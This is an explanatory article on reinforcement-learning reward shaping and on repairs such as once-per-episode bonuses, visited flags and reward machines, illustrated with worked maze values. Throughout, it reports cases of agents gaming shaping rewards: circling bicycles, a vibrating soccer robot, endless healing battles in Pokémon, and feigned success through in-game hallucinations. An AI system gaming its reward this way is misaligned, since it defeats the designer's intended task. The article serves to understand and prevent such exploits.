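# Repairing exploitable reward shaping with one-time bonuses, state augmentation and annealing

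## Why hand-made shaping rewards are exploited and what a repair must achieve

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer starts with a task reward, which scores the intended outcome, such as reaching the end of a maze. If that reward comes too rarely to learn from, the designer adds a shaping reward for apparent progress. This technique, called reward shaping, often speeds up learning a great deal, but it has a well-known failure in which the agent learns to collect the shaping reward over and over and never finishes the task. Behaviour that earns shaping reward without advancing the task is called an exploit.

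The standard fix is to rebuild the shaping reward from a potential function, so that the agent gains nothing by repeating such loops. Designers often do not do this, and several easier repairs are available. They can give each bonus only once, record past bonuses in the state, lower the weight of the shaping reward to zero during training, or keep the shaping and task rewards separate inside the learner.

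### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, such as a cell of a maze or the tilt and speed of a bicycle. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′, and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state.

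The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here rₙ is the reward on the nth move, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses 1% of its worth with each move of delay and about half after 69 moves. The value V(s) of a policy is its average return from state s. Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. An optimal policy has the highest value any policy can reach.

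A task reward is sparse when nearly every move gives no reward. The agent must reach the goal by chance before it has anything to learn from, and even then it cannot easily tell which earlier moves helped. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, call the number of decisions before accurate feedback arrives the reward horizon, and they explain shaping as a way to shorten it. They tested the idea on a simulated two-legged walker, in episodes (attempts) of about 30 actions. With a shaping reward after every action, the walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes. It needed 2,700 episodes when they gave the average of the same reward only every fifth action, 4,500 when they gave it every fifteenth, and 7,000 with no shaping.

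A fivefold saving matters when training takes a lot of experience. OpenAI Five, a system for playing the video game Dota 2, also used shaping rewards. It went through 180 years' worth of play per day of training, according to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020).

Shaping replaces the task reward R with

R′ = R + λF

where F is the shaping reward and λ, the shaping weight, sets how much it counts. In the ordinary set-up the learner receives only the sum. Nothing in that number marks which part came from the task.

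### How an exploit comes to pay

An agent can exploit shaping rewards when those around some cycle of states sum to more than zero. It can repeat the cycle as often as the episode allows, but it usually collects the reward for finishing the task only once.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example without discounting. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To hurry the agent along, the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction but mistakenly adds no penalty for moving back. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and returns to where it was. By repeating this enough times, it can earn more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal.

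In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

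*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discusses the other standard case, a soccer robot, alongside the bicycle. The robot earned a shaping reward for touching the ball, a sensible hint for a beginner. It learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate, touching it repeatedly. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, notes that the robot therefore never tries to score. Parr also describes a version of the bicycle problem with a bonus for staying upright, in which the agent may do best to circle indefinitely if turning towards the goal risks a fall. The circling need not go in any particular direction, because a bonus on every step rewards the agent simply for prolonging the episode.

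More training does not fix an exploitable shaping reward, because a competent learner should find the exploit. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reduced the bicycle problem to a 20-by-20 grid, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. They gave the agent a shaping reward of 1 for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent reached the goal less and less as it learned, because it found a cycle that earned reward.

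The damage depends on the task. Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried a hand-made bonus on cart-pole, a standard problem in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Their bonus rewarded pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole leaned. It did much less harm there than on the grid because the task in cart-pole is to keep going as long as possible. But an agent that held the pole perfectly still would have earned no bonus. The best policy for the task was therefore no longer the best for the combined reward, a problem that a designer watching only for circling would have missed.

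These cases are old and involve small systems, but the problem persists. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. Many concern agents that gamed a reward. They observe that shaping can make an otherwise intractable task learnable, and that it does so by replacing the true objective with a proxy.

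### The checkpoint example

In a small example maze, the direct route from the start reaches the goal on the 6th move. Reaching the goal gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. On its 2nd move, the agent can instead reach a checkpoint in a dead-end side passage. To encourage exploration, the designer gives a shaping reward of 1 every time the agent enters the checkpoint. The checkpoint is a milestone, meaning an event that the designer believes is on the way to the goal, although in this maze that belief is wrong.

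Take γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, and multiply the reward on the nth move by γⁿ⁻¹. The direct route is worth

10 × 0.99⁵ = 9.51.

The alternative is to walk to the checkpoint and then step out and back in for ever. This earns 1 on moves 2, 4, 6 and so on:

0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) = 49.75.

The loop is worth more than five times as much as solving the maze, although its task reward is zero. Looping has already earned more than solving the maze by the 11th entry, on move 22, when the agent has collected 9.87.

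Making the bonus smaller does not reliably solve the problem. A bonus of 0.2, a fiftieth of the prize at the goal, still makes the loop worth 9.95. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) point out that designers can keep reducing the weight of the extra reward until the bad behaviour disappears, but this may also reduce the reward's benefit and in general guarantees nothing about the optimal policy.

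Lowering the discount factor to γ = 0.9 would work in this particular maze, because the direct route would then be worth 5.90 and the loop 4.74. But it would also make the agent short-sighted. A goal fifty moves away would be worth only 0.06, and long tasks with sparse rewards are the ones that lead designers to use shaping.

### Potential-based shaping, and why designers often go without it

Ng and colleagues found a form of shaping that avoids the problem altogether. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the discounted change in potential on every move:

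F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole path, the potential added on arriving in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ of the starting state remains, whatever the agent does. Every policy's value at a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s), and the optimal policies stay the same. In tasks that end, the potential must be zero at the end of the episode. Otherwise, as Forbes and colleagues explain, a leftover term depends on where the agent finishes and can change which policy is best.

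In the maze, suppose the designer gives the checkpoint a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. Entering the checkpoint now gives a shaping reward of 0.99, and leaving it gives −1. After discounting, entering on move 2 adds 0.9801 to the return and leaving on move 3 subtracts the same amount. Stepping in and out forever therefore has a return of 0, while the direct route still has a return of 9.51.

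Despite this guarantee, people still shape rewards in other ways, mainly because useful advice is hard to write as a potential. People tend to know what an agent should do ("push the cart towards the lean") rather than how much each state is worth. Potentials can also be defined over pairs of states and actions, but Harutyunyan and colleagues show that these can cancel the advice. Suppose an expert wants to encourage action a in two states, s₁ and s₂, and gives both pairs a potential of 1. If a leads from s₁ to s₂, an agent that takes it twice in a row gets an undiscounted shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0 on the first step, so the advice no longer encourages that step. The expert would need to know the layout of the environment to avoid this, and usually does not.

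Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed that the agent learn a suitable potential from arbitrary advice while learning the task. Behboudian and colleagues later found an error in the proof and showed that the method could change the optimal policy. They derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but in their experiments the corrected method no longer sped up learning, even with good advice.

The potential form also helps less than its reputation suggests. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for common algorithms that keep a table of Q-values, adding the shaping reward has the same effect on learning as starting the table at Φ and leaving the shaping reward out. The potential is therefore a first guess that training corrects, and a poor guess can slow the agent down. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based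 Rewards* (2023) found that potential-based terms sped up convergence only marginally over ordinary shaping, but were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them, which helps when tuning a robot by hand. Until then, most work in robotics had used ordinary shaping.

### Three tests for a repair

A designer who keeps an ordinary bonus and wants to stop the exploit can judge any repair by three tests.

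A repair should ensure that no loop the agent can repeat indefinitely keeps yielding a net shaping reward. In the maze, stepping in and out of the checkpoint has to stop producing one.

A repair should also preserve the ranking of policies under the task reward. If one policy earns more task reward than another, it should still score higher once the repaired bonus is added. A repair that fully meets this requirement cannot leave the agent with a loop worth more than the goal, but removing such loops is not enough to meet it, because the bonus may still change which of two routes to the goal scores higher. The ranking of suboptimal policies matters too, because training on a hard task rarely finds the optimal policy, and the designer gets whichever good policy the agent found. Potential-based shaping preserves the whole ranking, since the shift in value that Klassen derives holds for every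 policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any shaping reward outside the potential form may make a suboptimal policy look best. Adjusting the values of a fixed bonus on states and actions therefore cannot give a general guarantee. A repair has to change something else, such as what the state contains, how long the bonus lasts, or where the learner uses it, or else rely on some known feature of the task.

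Finally, the repair should keep the gain in learning speed. Deleting the shaping reward passes the first two tests, but Laud and DeJong's walker then needs 7,000 episodes to learn instead of 1,400. A more sophisticated repair can also lose the gain, as the corrected method of Behboudian and colleagues does. The fair measure of speed is the number of episodes the agent needs to reach a given level of task reward. The shaping reward should be left out because an agent riding a bicycle in circles can collect enough of it to make the total reward rise steeply.

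## Paying each milestone bonus only once

The simplest repair is to keep the bonus but give it only once per milestone in each episode. The environment records which milestones it has already rewarded during the episode. In the maze, the agent gets 1 for its first visit to the checkpoint and nothing for stepping out and back in.

### The rule and the limit it sets

Designers usually put the rule in a wrapper, a layer of code between the environment and the learner that can change the reward on its way through. If b(m) is the bonus for milestone m, the wrapper works as follows:

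1. At the start of every episode, empty the set of paid milestones.
2. After every move, begin with the task reward.
3. For each milestone m that the agent reached on that move, check whether m is in the set. If it is not, add λb(m) to the reward and put m in the set.
4. Give the learner the total.

A milestone can enter the set only once per episode. With n milestones, all with positive bonuses, the shaping reward for the whole episode therefore cannot exceed

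λ(b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ),

however long the episode lasts. Discounting can only lower the amount. An agent that repeats a cycle for ever may collect some bonuses at first, but the cycle contains a finite number of milestones, and after those every further lap earns nothing. In the maze, the loop is now worth 0.99 instead of 49.75, while the direct route is still worth 9.51.

This works even if the bonus is large. Suppose the checkpoint gave 20, twice the prize at the goal. Once an agent has collected the 20, it can get nothing more from the checkpoint, so it still does best to go on to the goal, provided it can get there before the episode ends. A large bonus may well change its route, though. The rule also makes the reward depend on what happened earlier in the episode, so the agent needs to see which bonuses it has already collected.

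Emptying the set at the start of each episode keeps the bonus useful as a guide. Otherwise, the agent would receive each bonus only once during training, which is rarely enough to learn from.

A gentler version shrinks the bonus with each visit. Borgarelli, Enea and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Augmentation in Reinforcement Learning for Testing Distributed Systems*, trained agents to search for bugs in software that runs across several machines. Their agent earns 1 the first time it takes an action in a given state and 1/k the kth time, counting over the whole of training, which pushes it towards states it has not tried. A designer could instead count visits to the maze checkpoint afresh in each episode and add up the bonuses as usual. The loop would then be worth

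0.99 + 0.99³/2 + 0.99⁵/3 + … = 3.96,

which is well below 9.51. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so there is no fixed ceiling of the kind that the once-only rule provides. With a starting bonus of 3, the loop would be worth 11.87 and would beat the goal again.

### Ordered checkpoints, caps and best-so-far marks

A plain set of milestones doesn't record the order in which the agent reaches them. On a race track, a car could reverse over the start line and collect the last checkpoint first. Designers can prevent this by replacing the set with a counter, so only the next checkpoint in the sequence earns a bonus. Borgarelli and colleagues use an ordered list of this kind, which they call waypoints. In software where several machines must agree on a shared record, the machines might reach one waypoint when they elect a leader and another when they commit an entry. However, the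 designer has to know the right order. If the agent finds a shortcut that skips checkpoint 3, it earns no bonus for any later checkpoint under a strict counter.

Some milestones are worth reaching several times. An agent in a crafting game may need eight logs, so the designer might give a bonus of 1/8 for each of the first eight and nothing for any more. With this cap, the agent has no incentive to keep chopping wood for the rest of the episode.

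Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, used a softer cap. Their agent played a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player travels between towns and trains a team of creatures by fighting. Part of the reward was based on the team's combined level, at 0.5 per level, and they cut that rate to a quarter once the total passed 22. This was meant to discourage grinding, or repeatedly fighting weak wild creatures to gain levels, though grinding past the cap still earned some reward. The agent did not clearly need the level reward. It completed an average of 4.19 of seven story milestones with it and 4.60 without it, a difference within the spread between runs.

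For progress along a line, a single number can replace the set. The wrapper stores the furthest position x that the agent has reached in the episode and rewards only distance beyond it. If an agent moves from 0 to 100, goes back to 60 and then advances to 120, it receives 100, then nothing, then 20. Going back and forth over the same ground adds no reward, so the total can never exceed the length of the course.

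OpenAI researchers used this reward for agents that played *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a video game in which the player runs through a level from left to right. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes a benchmark whose official reward is proportional to the change in horizontal position, so moving left loses as much reward as moving right gains. This also prevents an agent from accumulating unlimited reward by moving back and forth. But many levels require the player to go backwards. In one level, an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to go back, around an obstacle and past the earlier best position, and the cumulative reward stays below its previous peak during that time. An agent that learns from immediate rewards can easily learn not to go back at all.

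Nichol and colleagues therefore rewarded their agents for increases in the maximum position. This removed the penalty for going left, and they report a sizable gain in performance. The changed reward still doesn't indicate when to turn back or how far to go. Their best agent averaged 3,128 points on the test levels, compared with 7,438 for human players.

### The checkpoint reward in Google Research Football

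Google Research Football is a simulated football game that researchers use to train and compare agents. The task reward is 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. Agents rarely score early in training, so the developers added an optional checkpoint reward. They divided the opponent's side of the pitch into ten zones by distance from the goal, and the team earns 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each zone during an episode. Passing back and forth across a boundary earns nothing extra. The ten bonuses add up to 1, the same as the reward for one goal.

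A team can score from a distance without ever having had the ball in the nearest zones, so under a plain once-only rule a long shot would earn less than dribbling the ball into the net. The environment avoids this by paying all the outstanding checkpoints when the team scores. *What are possible rewards when checkpoints are enabled?* (Januszewski, 2020), a user's post to the project's mailing list, includes a log of 32 episodes of random play in front of an empty goal. Four single steps gave a reward of 2.0, which is a goal plus all ten checkpoints, and one gave 1.1, a goal plus the one checkpoint still outstanding.

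In a practice scenario that ends with the first goal, every scoring episode therefore has the same total reward of 2.0 before discounting. The bonus cannot make one way of scoring worth more than another, except through when it is given. This partly preserves the ranking of policies, unlike an ordinary one-time bonus.

In the developers' tests, learners that adjust the policy directly improved much faster with the checkpoints than without them, while a learner based on Q-values did about equally well either way. Researchers still use the reward. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a lone attacker who must get past defenders and a goalkeeper, with the same ceiling of 2.0 per episode.

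### How much faster agents learn

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) studies milestones that the agent can visit at most once per episode, called one-way intermediate states. The researchers first used a small version of Pac-Man, in which the agent must eat every food pellet in a maze before a ghost catches it. Each pellet disappears when eaten, so the agent can earn a reward for it only once. The agent received 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The researchers trained agents under four reward schemes using Q-learning, a method that learns Q-values by trial and error, and measured how often the agents won.

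| Shaping reward | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

The food reward mainly sped up training. After 1,000 episodes, the agent with it reached 78.0%, compared with 0.6% for the agent without it, but by 1,500 episodes the agent without it had almost caught up. Making each pellet worth as much as a win did no harm, presumably because the agent wins by eating all the pellets.

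The survival reward made the agent play badly even though the food reward was still there. Surviving ten steps gives as much reward as winning, and winning ends the episode, which stops the survival reward. The agent concentrated on dodging the ghost, neglected the food and eventually got caught. Making some bonuses one-time may therefore help very little if even one repeatable reward remains.

Zhai and colleagues explain the saving in time with value iteration, a procedure that recalculates the value of every state from the values of its neighbours, over and over. All values start at zero, and each sweep applies

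Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a, s′) + γVₖ(s′)].

Suppose only the goal gives a reward, of size B. Each sweep spreads positive values one step further from the goal, so after k sweeps a state at distance d from the goal has the value γᵈ⁻¹B if d ≤ k, and zero otherwise. An agent that always moves towards the highest value has nothing to follow until positive values reach the start, which takes as many sweeps as there are steps from the start to the goal.

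Now place one-way milestones m₁ to m_N along the route, so that the agent has to pass all of them in order. Each gives a bonus, and a wave of positive values spreads back from every milestone at the same time. At the start, the agent only needs the wave from the first milestone to have arrived. It follows the rising values to m₁, cannot go back to collect that bonus again, and follows the next wave to m₂. The number of sweeps required is therefore the longest gap,

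max{D(start, m₁), D(m₁, m₂), …, D(m_N, goal)},

where D is the number of steps between two points. In a 4-by-4 grid that Zhai and colleagues use as an illustration, two milestones cut the number from 8 to 3. By the same formula, on a route of 100 steps with a milestone every 10, it would fall from 100 to 10. Adding more milestones to a gap that is already short would save nothing.

The proof covers environments without randomness, equal bonuses and sweeps that update every state at once. When the agent can choose between routes with different milestones, the proof needs further conditions on the size of the rewards, and the agent might not take the shortest route.

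Learning by trial and error is less orderly, so Zhai and colleagues also ran experiments. In a small maze with a single path, agents received a reward of 10 for finishing and 1 for each of several marked squares, once per episode. After 36 episodes, all 100 Q-learning agents solved the maze, compared with 10 out of 100 when only finishing earned a reward. In a larger puzzle with keys and locked doors, agents received 2 for picking up a key or opening a door. After 80 episodes, all 100 agents succeeded, compared with 10 without the bonuses. Only 74 of the agents without bonuses succeeded even after 160 episodes. The researchers saw a similar advantage with three deep-learning methods.

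The benefit can be larger still in a long game. Pleines and colleagues gave the Pokémon agent a reward of 0.005 the first time it reached each map position in an episode. With this bonus, it visited 4,275 positions per episode on average and usually reached the second gym town. When they removed the bonus and kept the other rewards, it visited 35 positions and completed no story milestones.

### A trap for an agent that can return

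To show why the milestones have to be one-way, Zhai and colleagues give an example with a goal worth 10, a milestone worth 100 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent can re-enter the milestone state simply by walking into a wall beside it, and the environment pays the 100 again each time. Staying there for ever is worth

100 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.9² × 100 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000.

Further computation doesn't help. The milestone already looks better than the goal after one sweep, and each later sweep widens the gap, so the agent never leaves the milestone.

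Zhai and colleagues suggest giving relatively small rewards to milestones that the agent can revisit. In their example, even an agent one step from the goal would move on only if the milestone reward were less than 1, because waiting to collect it once more would reduce the value of the goal from 10 to 9. If the goal were further away, the reward would have to be smaller still.

The rewards for OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, follow this pattern. The system received 5 for winning and between 2.25 and 6 for destroying a major enemy building, which the team can do only once per building. It received much less for things it could collect throughout the game, such as 0.002 per unit of experience and 0.006 per unit of gold. These small amounts made farming less attractive but didn't cap the total reward from it, so this arrangement depends on tuning in a way that the once-only rule does not.

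### How the rule fails in code

The argument for a fixed ceiling depends on the set of paid milestones lasting for the whole episode. Many games revive a dead player and continue the episode. If the wrapper empties the set when this happens, the agent can gain more reward by repeatedly collecting the bonuses near the starting point and dying.

The end of an episode is different because the return includes no later rewards, so the agent gains nothing now from bonuses in the next attempt. A wrapper should therefore empty the set only when the learner also ends the return. In the Sonic benchmark, losing a life ends the episode, so the wrapper can safely empty the set at death. In the Minecraft environment of *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), an agent that dies drops all its items and reappears near its original starting point in the same world, and the ten-minute episode continues. If a designer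 rewarded gathering items and emptied the set at death, the agent could gather them again for a second bonus.

The same problem can arise at the boundary between levels. In OpenAI's code for an agent that plays *Super Mario Bros.*, the file *wrappers.py* rewards only a new maximum position and resets the maximum to zero whenever the level changes. It also keeps a list of the levels visited but does not use it to calculate the reward. This does little harm in a game that normally moves forward from one level to the next. But if a door connected two levels, the agent could walk back and forth through it and be rewarded for its full horizontal position again after every crossing.

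A second failure occurs when the agent can undo a milestone. If the wrapper caps log bonuses by checking how many logs the agent is carrying, the agent can drop a log and pick it up again for another bonus, so the wrapper has to count the bonuses it has given. Borgarelli and colleagues' program recomputes the current waypoint from the state after each step, so a run can fall back to an earlier waypoint and pass the later one again. The program has an option to treat the final waypoint as reached for the rest of the episode once the agent reaches it.

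Pleines and colleagues rewarded agents for restoring their team's health without keeping such a record. Bringing one creature from zero to full health earned 2.5, while beating a trainer earned 2. Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats, which can heal themselves by draining health. Bulbasaur can do the same, so the battles were nearly endless and kept producing healing rewards. These agents healed 399 times per episode on average, compared with 13 for agents that started with Squirtle, and none of them reached the second gym town. Without the healing reward, 26% of the Bulbasaur runs reached it.

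Removing the reward made most of the other agents do worse, so it was not a good general solution. They stopped visiting the healing centres, where defeated players restart, and so had to walk much further after each defeat. Rewarding each heal up to a fixed total per episode would have limited the exploit and still given agents a reason to use the centres.

Near-duplicate milestones cause problems even when the wrapper correctly records which bonuses the agent has received. The agent still can't earn more than the sum of all the bonuses, but that sum may be very large. If a designer gives a bonus for each new position and measures position to a hundredth of a tile, a single tile contains 10,000 milestones. An agent can then earn a large reward by shuffling around in a corner.

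Overlapping bonuses are a milder version of this problem. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026), another project on the same Pokémon game, gave 1.0 for moving to a new tile and another 0.5 for visiting a position for the first time. It also gave 10 for moving to a new map and 5 for entering a map for the first time in the episode. The two bonuses in each pair largely reward the same event, so its real weight is higher than either bonus alone. If "new map" means any map other than the previous one, the agent can also earn the 10 repeatedly by walking in and out of a door, even if the code correctly limits the 5 to first visits.

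Their reward also included 0.2 for each unit of distance moved, with no limit. In early experiments, their agents paced between two tiles to collect this reward. At their discount factor of 0.999, pacing forever would be worth about 200, ten times the reward for reaching the tall grass, which was the goal of one training stage.

Mudireddy and Patibandla responded by penalising agents for visiting a tile too often, repeating a pattern of actions or returning to the same small area. The share of episodes with heavy looping fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. They identified heavy looping by repeated visits and action patterns, much the same behaviour they had penalised. The fall therefore shows that the penalties suppressed the loops, but it is weak evidence that the agents became better at the game.

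The record is also accurate only if the code detects milestones correctly. Januszewski's log of football rewards was missing some checkpoint rewards, and Anton Raichuk, one of the developers, traced the gaps to passes. The environment checks who has the ball every tenth of a second, so a player who passed between two checks never counted as having had it. Raichuk said the team was inclined to leave the error alone because correcting it would mean rerunning all their published experiments. That error only withheld bonuses, but a detector can also award one for an event that did not happen, and agents do exploit such errors. Dharna and colleagues include a case in which a game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to feign success. Awarding each bonus only once limits what the agent gets from a false milestone, but the agent still has no reason to reach the real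 one.

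## Adding a visited flag to the state

Under the once-only rule, stepping into the checkpoint earns the bonus on the first visit and nothing afterwards. An agent that sees only its position in the maze can't tell the two cases apart. For that agent, the bonus is no longer a Markov reward, and standard reinforcement learning theory does not cover it. Designers can fix this by adding a visited flag to the state, a bit that is 0 until the agent collects the bonus and 1 from then on.

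### What goes wrong without the flag

The side passage in the maze leads from the start through one cell to the checkpoint. To collect the bonus and still finish the maze, the agent has to enter the passage the first time it is at the start and take the direct route the second time. In the passage cell, it has to step toward the checkpoint on the way in and toward the start on the way out. A fixed rule that assigns one action to each position can't produce different actions on the two visits to either cell.

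If such a rule sends the agent down the direct route, the agent reaches the goal and misses the bonus, for a return of 9.51. If it sends the agent to the checkpoint, the agent collects one bonus, worth 0.99, and then steps in and out of the checkpoint until the episode ends. An agent that could see whether it had already collected the bonus would do better. It could reach the checkpoint on move 2, get back to the start on move 4 and reach the goal on move 10:

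0.99 + 10 × 0.99⁹ = 10.13.

The designer may not want this detour, but it is the best policy for the reward as written.

Choosing at random helps a little. Suppose the agent enters the passage on a quarter of its visits to the start, and in the passage cell goes forward or back with equal probability. It sometimes collects the bonus and always gets out eventually, but it wastes moves. This policy has a value of 9.53.

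Learning is also harder for an agent that records only positions, because the bonus seems to arrive at random. If the agent enters the checkpoint four times per episode, Q-learning averages one bonus over four entries and treats each entry as worth 0.25. It then values the loop as if every lap gave 0.25, for a total of 0.25 × 49.75 = 12.44, which is more than the value of the goal. The loop looks better than the goal whenever the average bonus per entry is above 0.19, or about one bonus in every five entries.

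If the agent loops for longer, the average bonus per checkpoint entry falls and the goal starts to look better. Once the agent is heading for the goal, it enters the checkpoint only occasionally, while exploring. Nearly all of those entries are first visits, so the average rises again. A learner without the flag may therefore keep returning to the loop, even though the once-only rule means that looping no longer increases the true return.

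*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) describes the same difficulty for any reward based on how often the agent has visited a state. If the agent can't see the counts, the reward seems to change over time, and there may be no optimal policy that depends only on what the agent currently observes.

### The augmented state

With state augmentation, the learner works with pairs (s, f), where s is the position and f is the flag. Every episode begins with f = 0. Let C(s′) be 1 if s′ is the checkpoint and 0 otherwise. After each move, the new flag is

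f′ = max(f, C(s′)),

so it switches to 1 at the checkpoint and stays there. The position changes exactly as before:

P((s′, f′) | (s, f), a) = P(s′ | s, a) for that value of f′, and 0 for the other.

If the bonus is b, the reward is

R′ = R(s, a, s′) + λb(f′ − f).

The difference f′ − f equals 1 on the first visit and 0 on every other move. The reward depends only on the current state-flag pair, the action and the next pair, so it is Markov again.

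In the maze, the best action now depends on the flag. The table gives the value of each choice, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

| Position and flag | Towards the checkpoint | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Start, f = 0 | 10.13 | 9.51 |
| Passage, f = 0 | 10.23 | 10.02 |
| Passage, f = 1 | 9.23 | 9.41 |
| Start, f = 1 | 9.32 | 9.51 |

Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, use a reward for the first visit to a state as their introductory example. Their process has two states, and adding one bit turns them into four, only one of which earns the reward. They consider an augmented process equivalent to the original when each augmented state corresponds to an original state with the same available actions and transition probabilities, and every possible history earns the same rewards in both.

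When these conditions hold, any policy for the augmented process corresponds to a history-dependent policy for the original process with the same value. An optimal policy for the pairs (s, f) therefore does as well as any agent could in the maze, even one with a perfect memory. The usual convergence results also apply. For example, tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every pair (s, f) it can reach.

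### What the flag costs

One flag at most doubles the number of states. With k milestones that the agent can reach in any order, there are 2ᵏ combinations of flags, so a maze with 100 positions and ten milestones could have 102,400 augmented states. If the agent must reach the milestones in a fixed order, a counter from 0 to k is enough, and the same maze has 1,100 augmented states.

Other versions of the once-only rule require different additions to the state. If the agent is rewarded for at most eight logs, the state needs a counter with nine values, from zero to eight. If the agent is rewarded for its furthest position, as in the Sonic experiments, the state needs to include the furthest position reached so far.

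A visited flag is unnecessary if the state already shows whether the agent has reached the milestone. In the small Pac-Man game that Zhai and colleagues used, the agent can see which pellets are missing, so a flag for each pellet would add no information. A flag is also unnecessary once the agent has passed through a one-way door and can't return to the milestone.

A neural network needs only k extra inputs, not a separate entry for every combination of flags. It still has to learn how to act under different combinations, including rare ones. Creus Castanyer and colleagues hypothesize that networks handle a larger set of states better than a reward that seems to change.

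### From flags to reward machines

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gives a general method for this. The designer describes the rewarded behaviour in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happened earlier, and an algorithm builds an equivalent Markov decision process. A one-time bonus for an event g corresponds to a formula meaning "g is true now and was not true at any earlier step". The designer can also use the logic to reward an event at most once every k steps, or only the first time it follows a command.

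The automatic construction can take a lot of memory or computation. As Thiébaux and colleagues explain, a simple version adds every part of the formula to the state, including facts that can no longer affect the reward. Another version removes the irrelevant facts but needs a computationally demanding analysis beforehand. Some rewards need a large record however the designer builds it, such as a reward for keeping a condition true over the last k steps, which can require k extra bits.

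*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the formula with a small automaton, which is always in one of a finite number of states and changes state when certain events occur. The designer specifies a set of machine states U, a starting state, a rule for moving between states and the reward function that applies in each one. A separate function detects the relevant events, such as picking up coffee. The learner then works with pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state, just as it works with (s, f).

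A one-time bonus needs a machine with two states, "unvisited" and "visited". In the unvisited state, entering the checkpoint earns the bonus and moves the machine to the visited state, where it stays. Larger machines can describe ordered milestones, alternatives and repeated laps. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples, an agent must bring coffee and mail to an office, fetching them in either order. The machine has four working states for what the agent has fetched: neither item, coffee only, mail only, and both.

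A finite machine can handle a bonus for the first eight logs, but not one that falls to 1/k on the kth visit in an episode of unlimited length, because it can't count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues also assume that the event detector never fails. If it sometimes misses a milestone, as the football environment did with fast passes, the machine state may no longer match what the agent did, and they leave open how to handle this. For a simple bonus, though, the wrapper can copy the flag from the record it uses to decide whether to give the bonus. The flag then shows whether the bonus is still available, even if the detector missed an earlier visit.

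### Reusing experience across machine states

Augmentation increases training time. Suppose an agent that stores its values in a table finds the goal several times before it first finds the checkpoint. All of that experience has f = 0, so when the agent later collects the bonus and returns to the start with f = 1, it has no learned values for the route to the goal and has to learn the route again.

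Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this by reusing each move. The flag doesn't affect where a move leads, and the designer's own code determines the reward, so the program can calculate what the move would have earned under any flag. For a real move from s to s′ by action a, the learner goes through every machine state u and does the following:

1. Work out which machine state u′ would have followed.
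2. Work out the reward r that the agent would have received.
3. Learn from the experience (s, u, a, r, s′, u′) as if it had happened.

With a neural network, the program adds these extra experiences to the replay buffer, the store of past moves from which the learner trains. The method requires an off-policy learner, which can learn from behaviour other than its current policy. Q-learning with a table still converges to an optimal policy, because the extra experiences follow the same probabilities as real ones.

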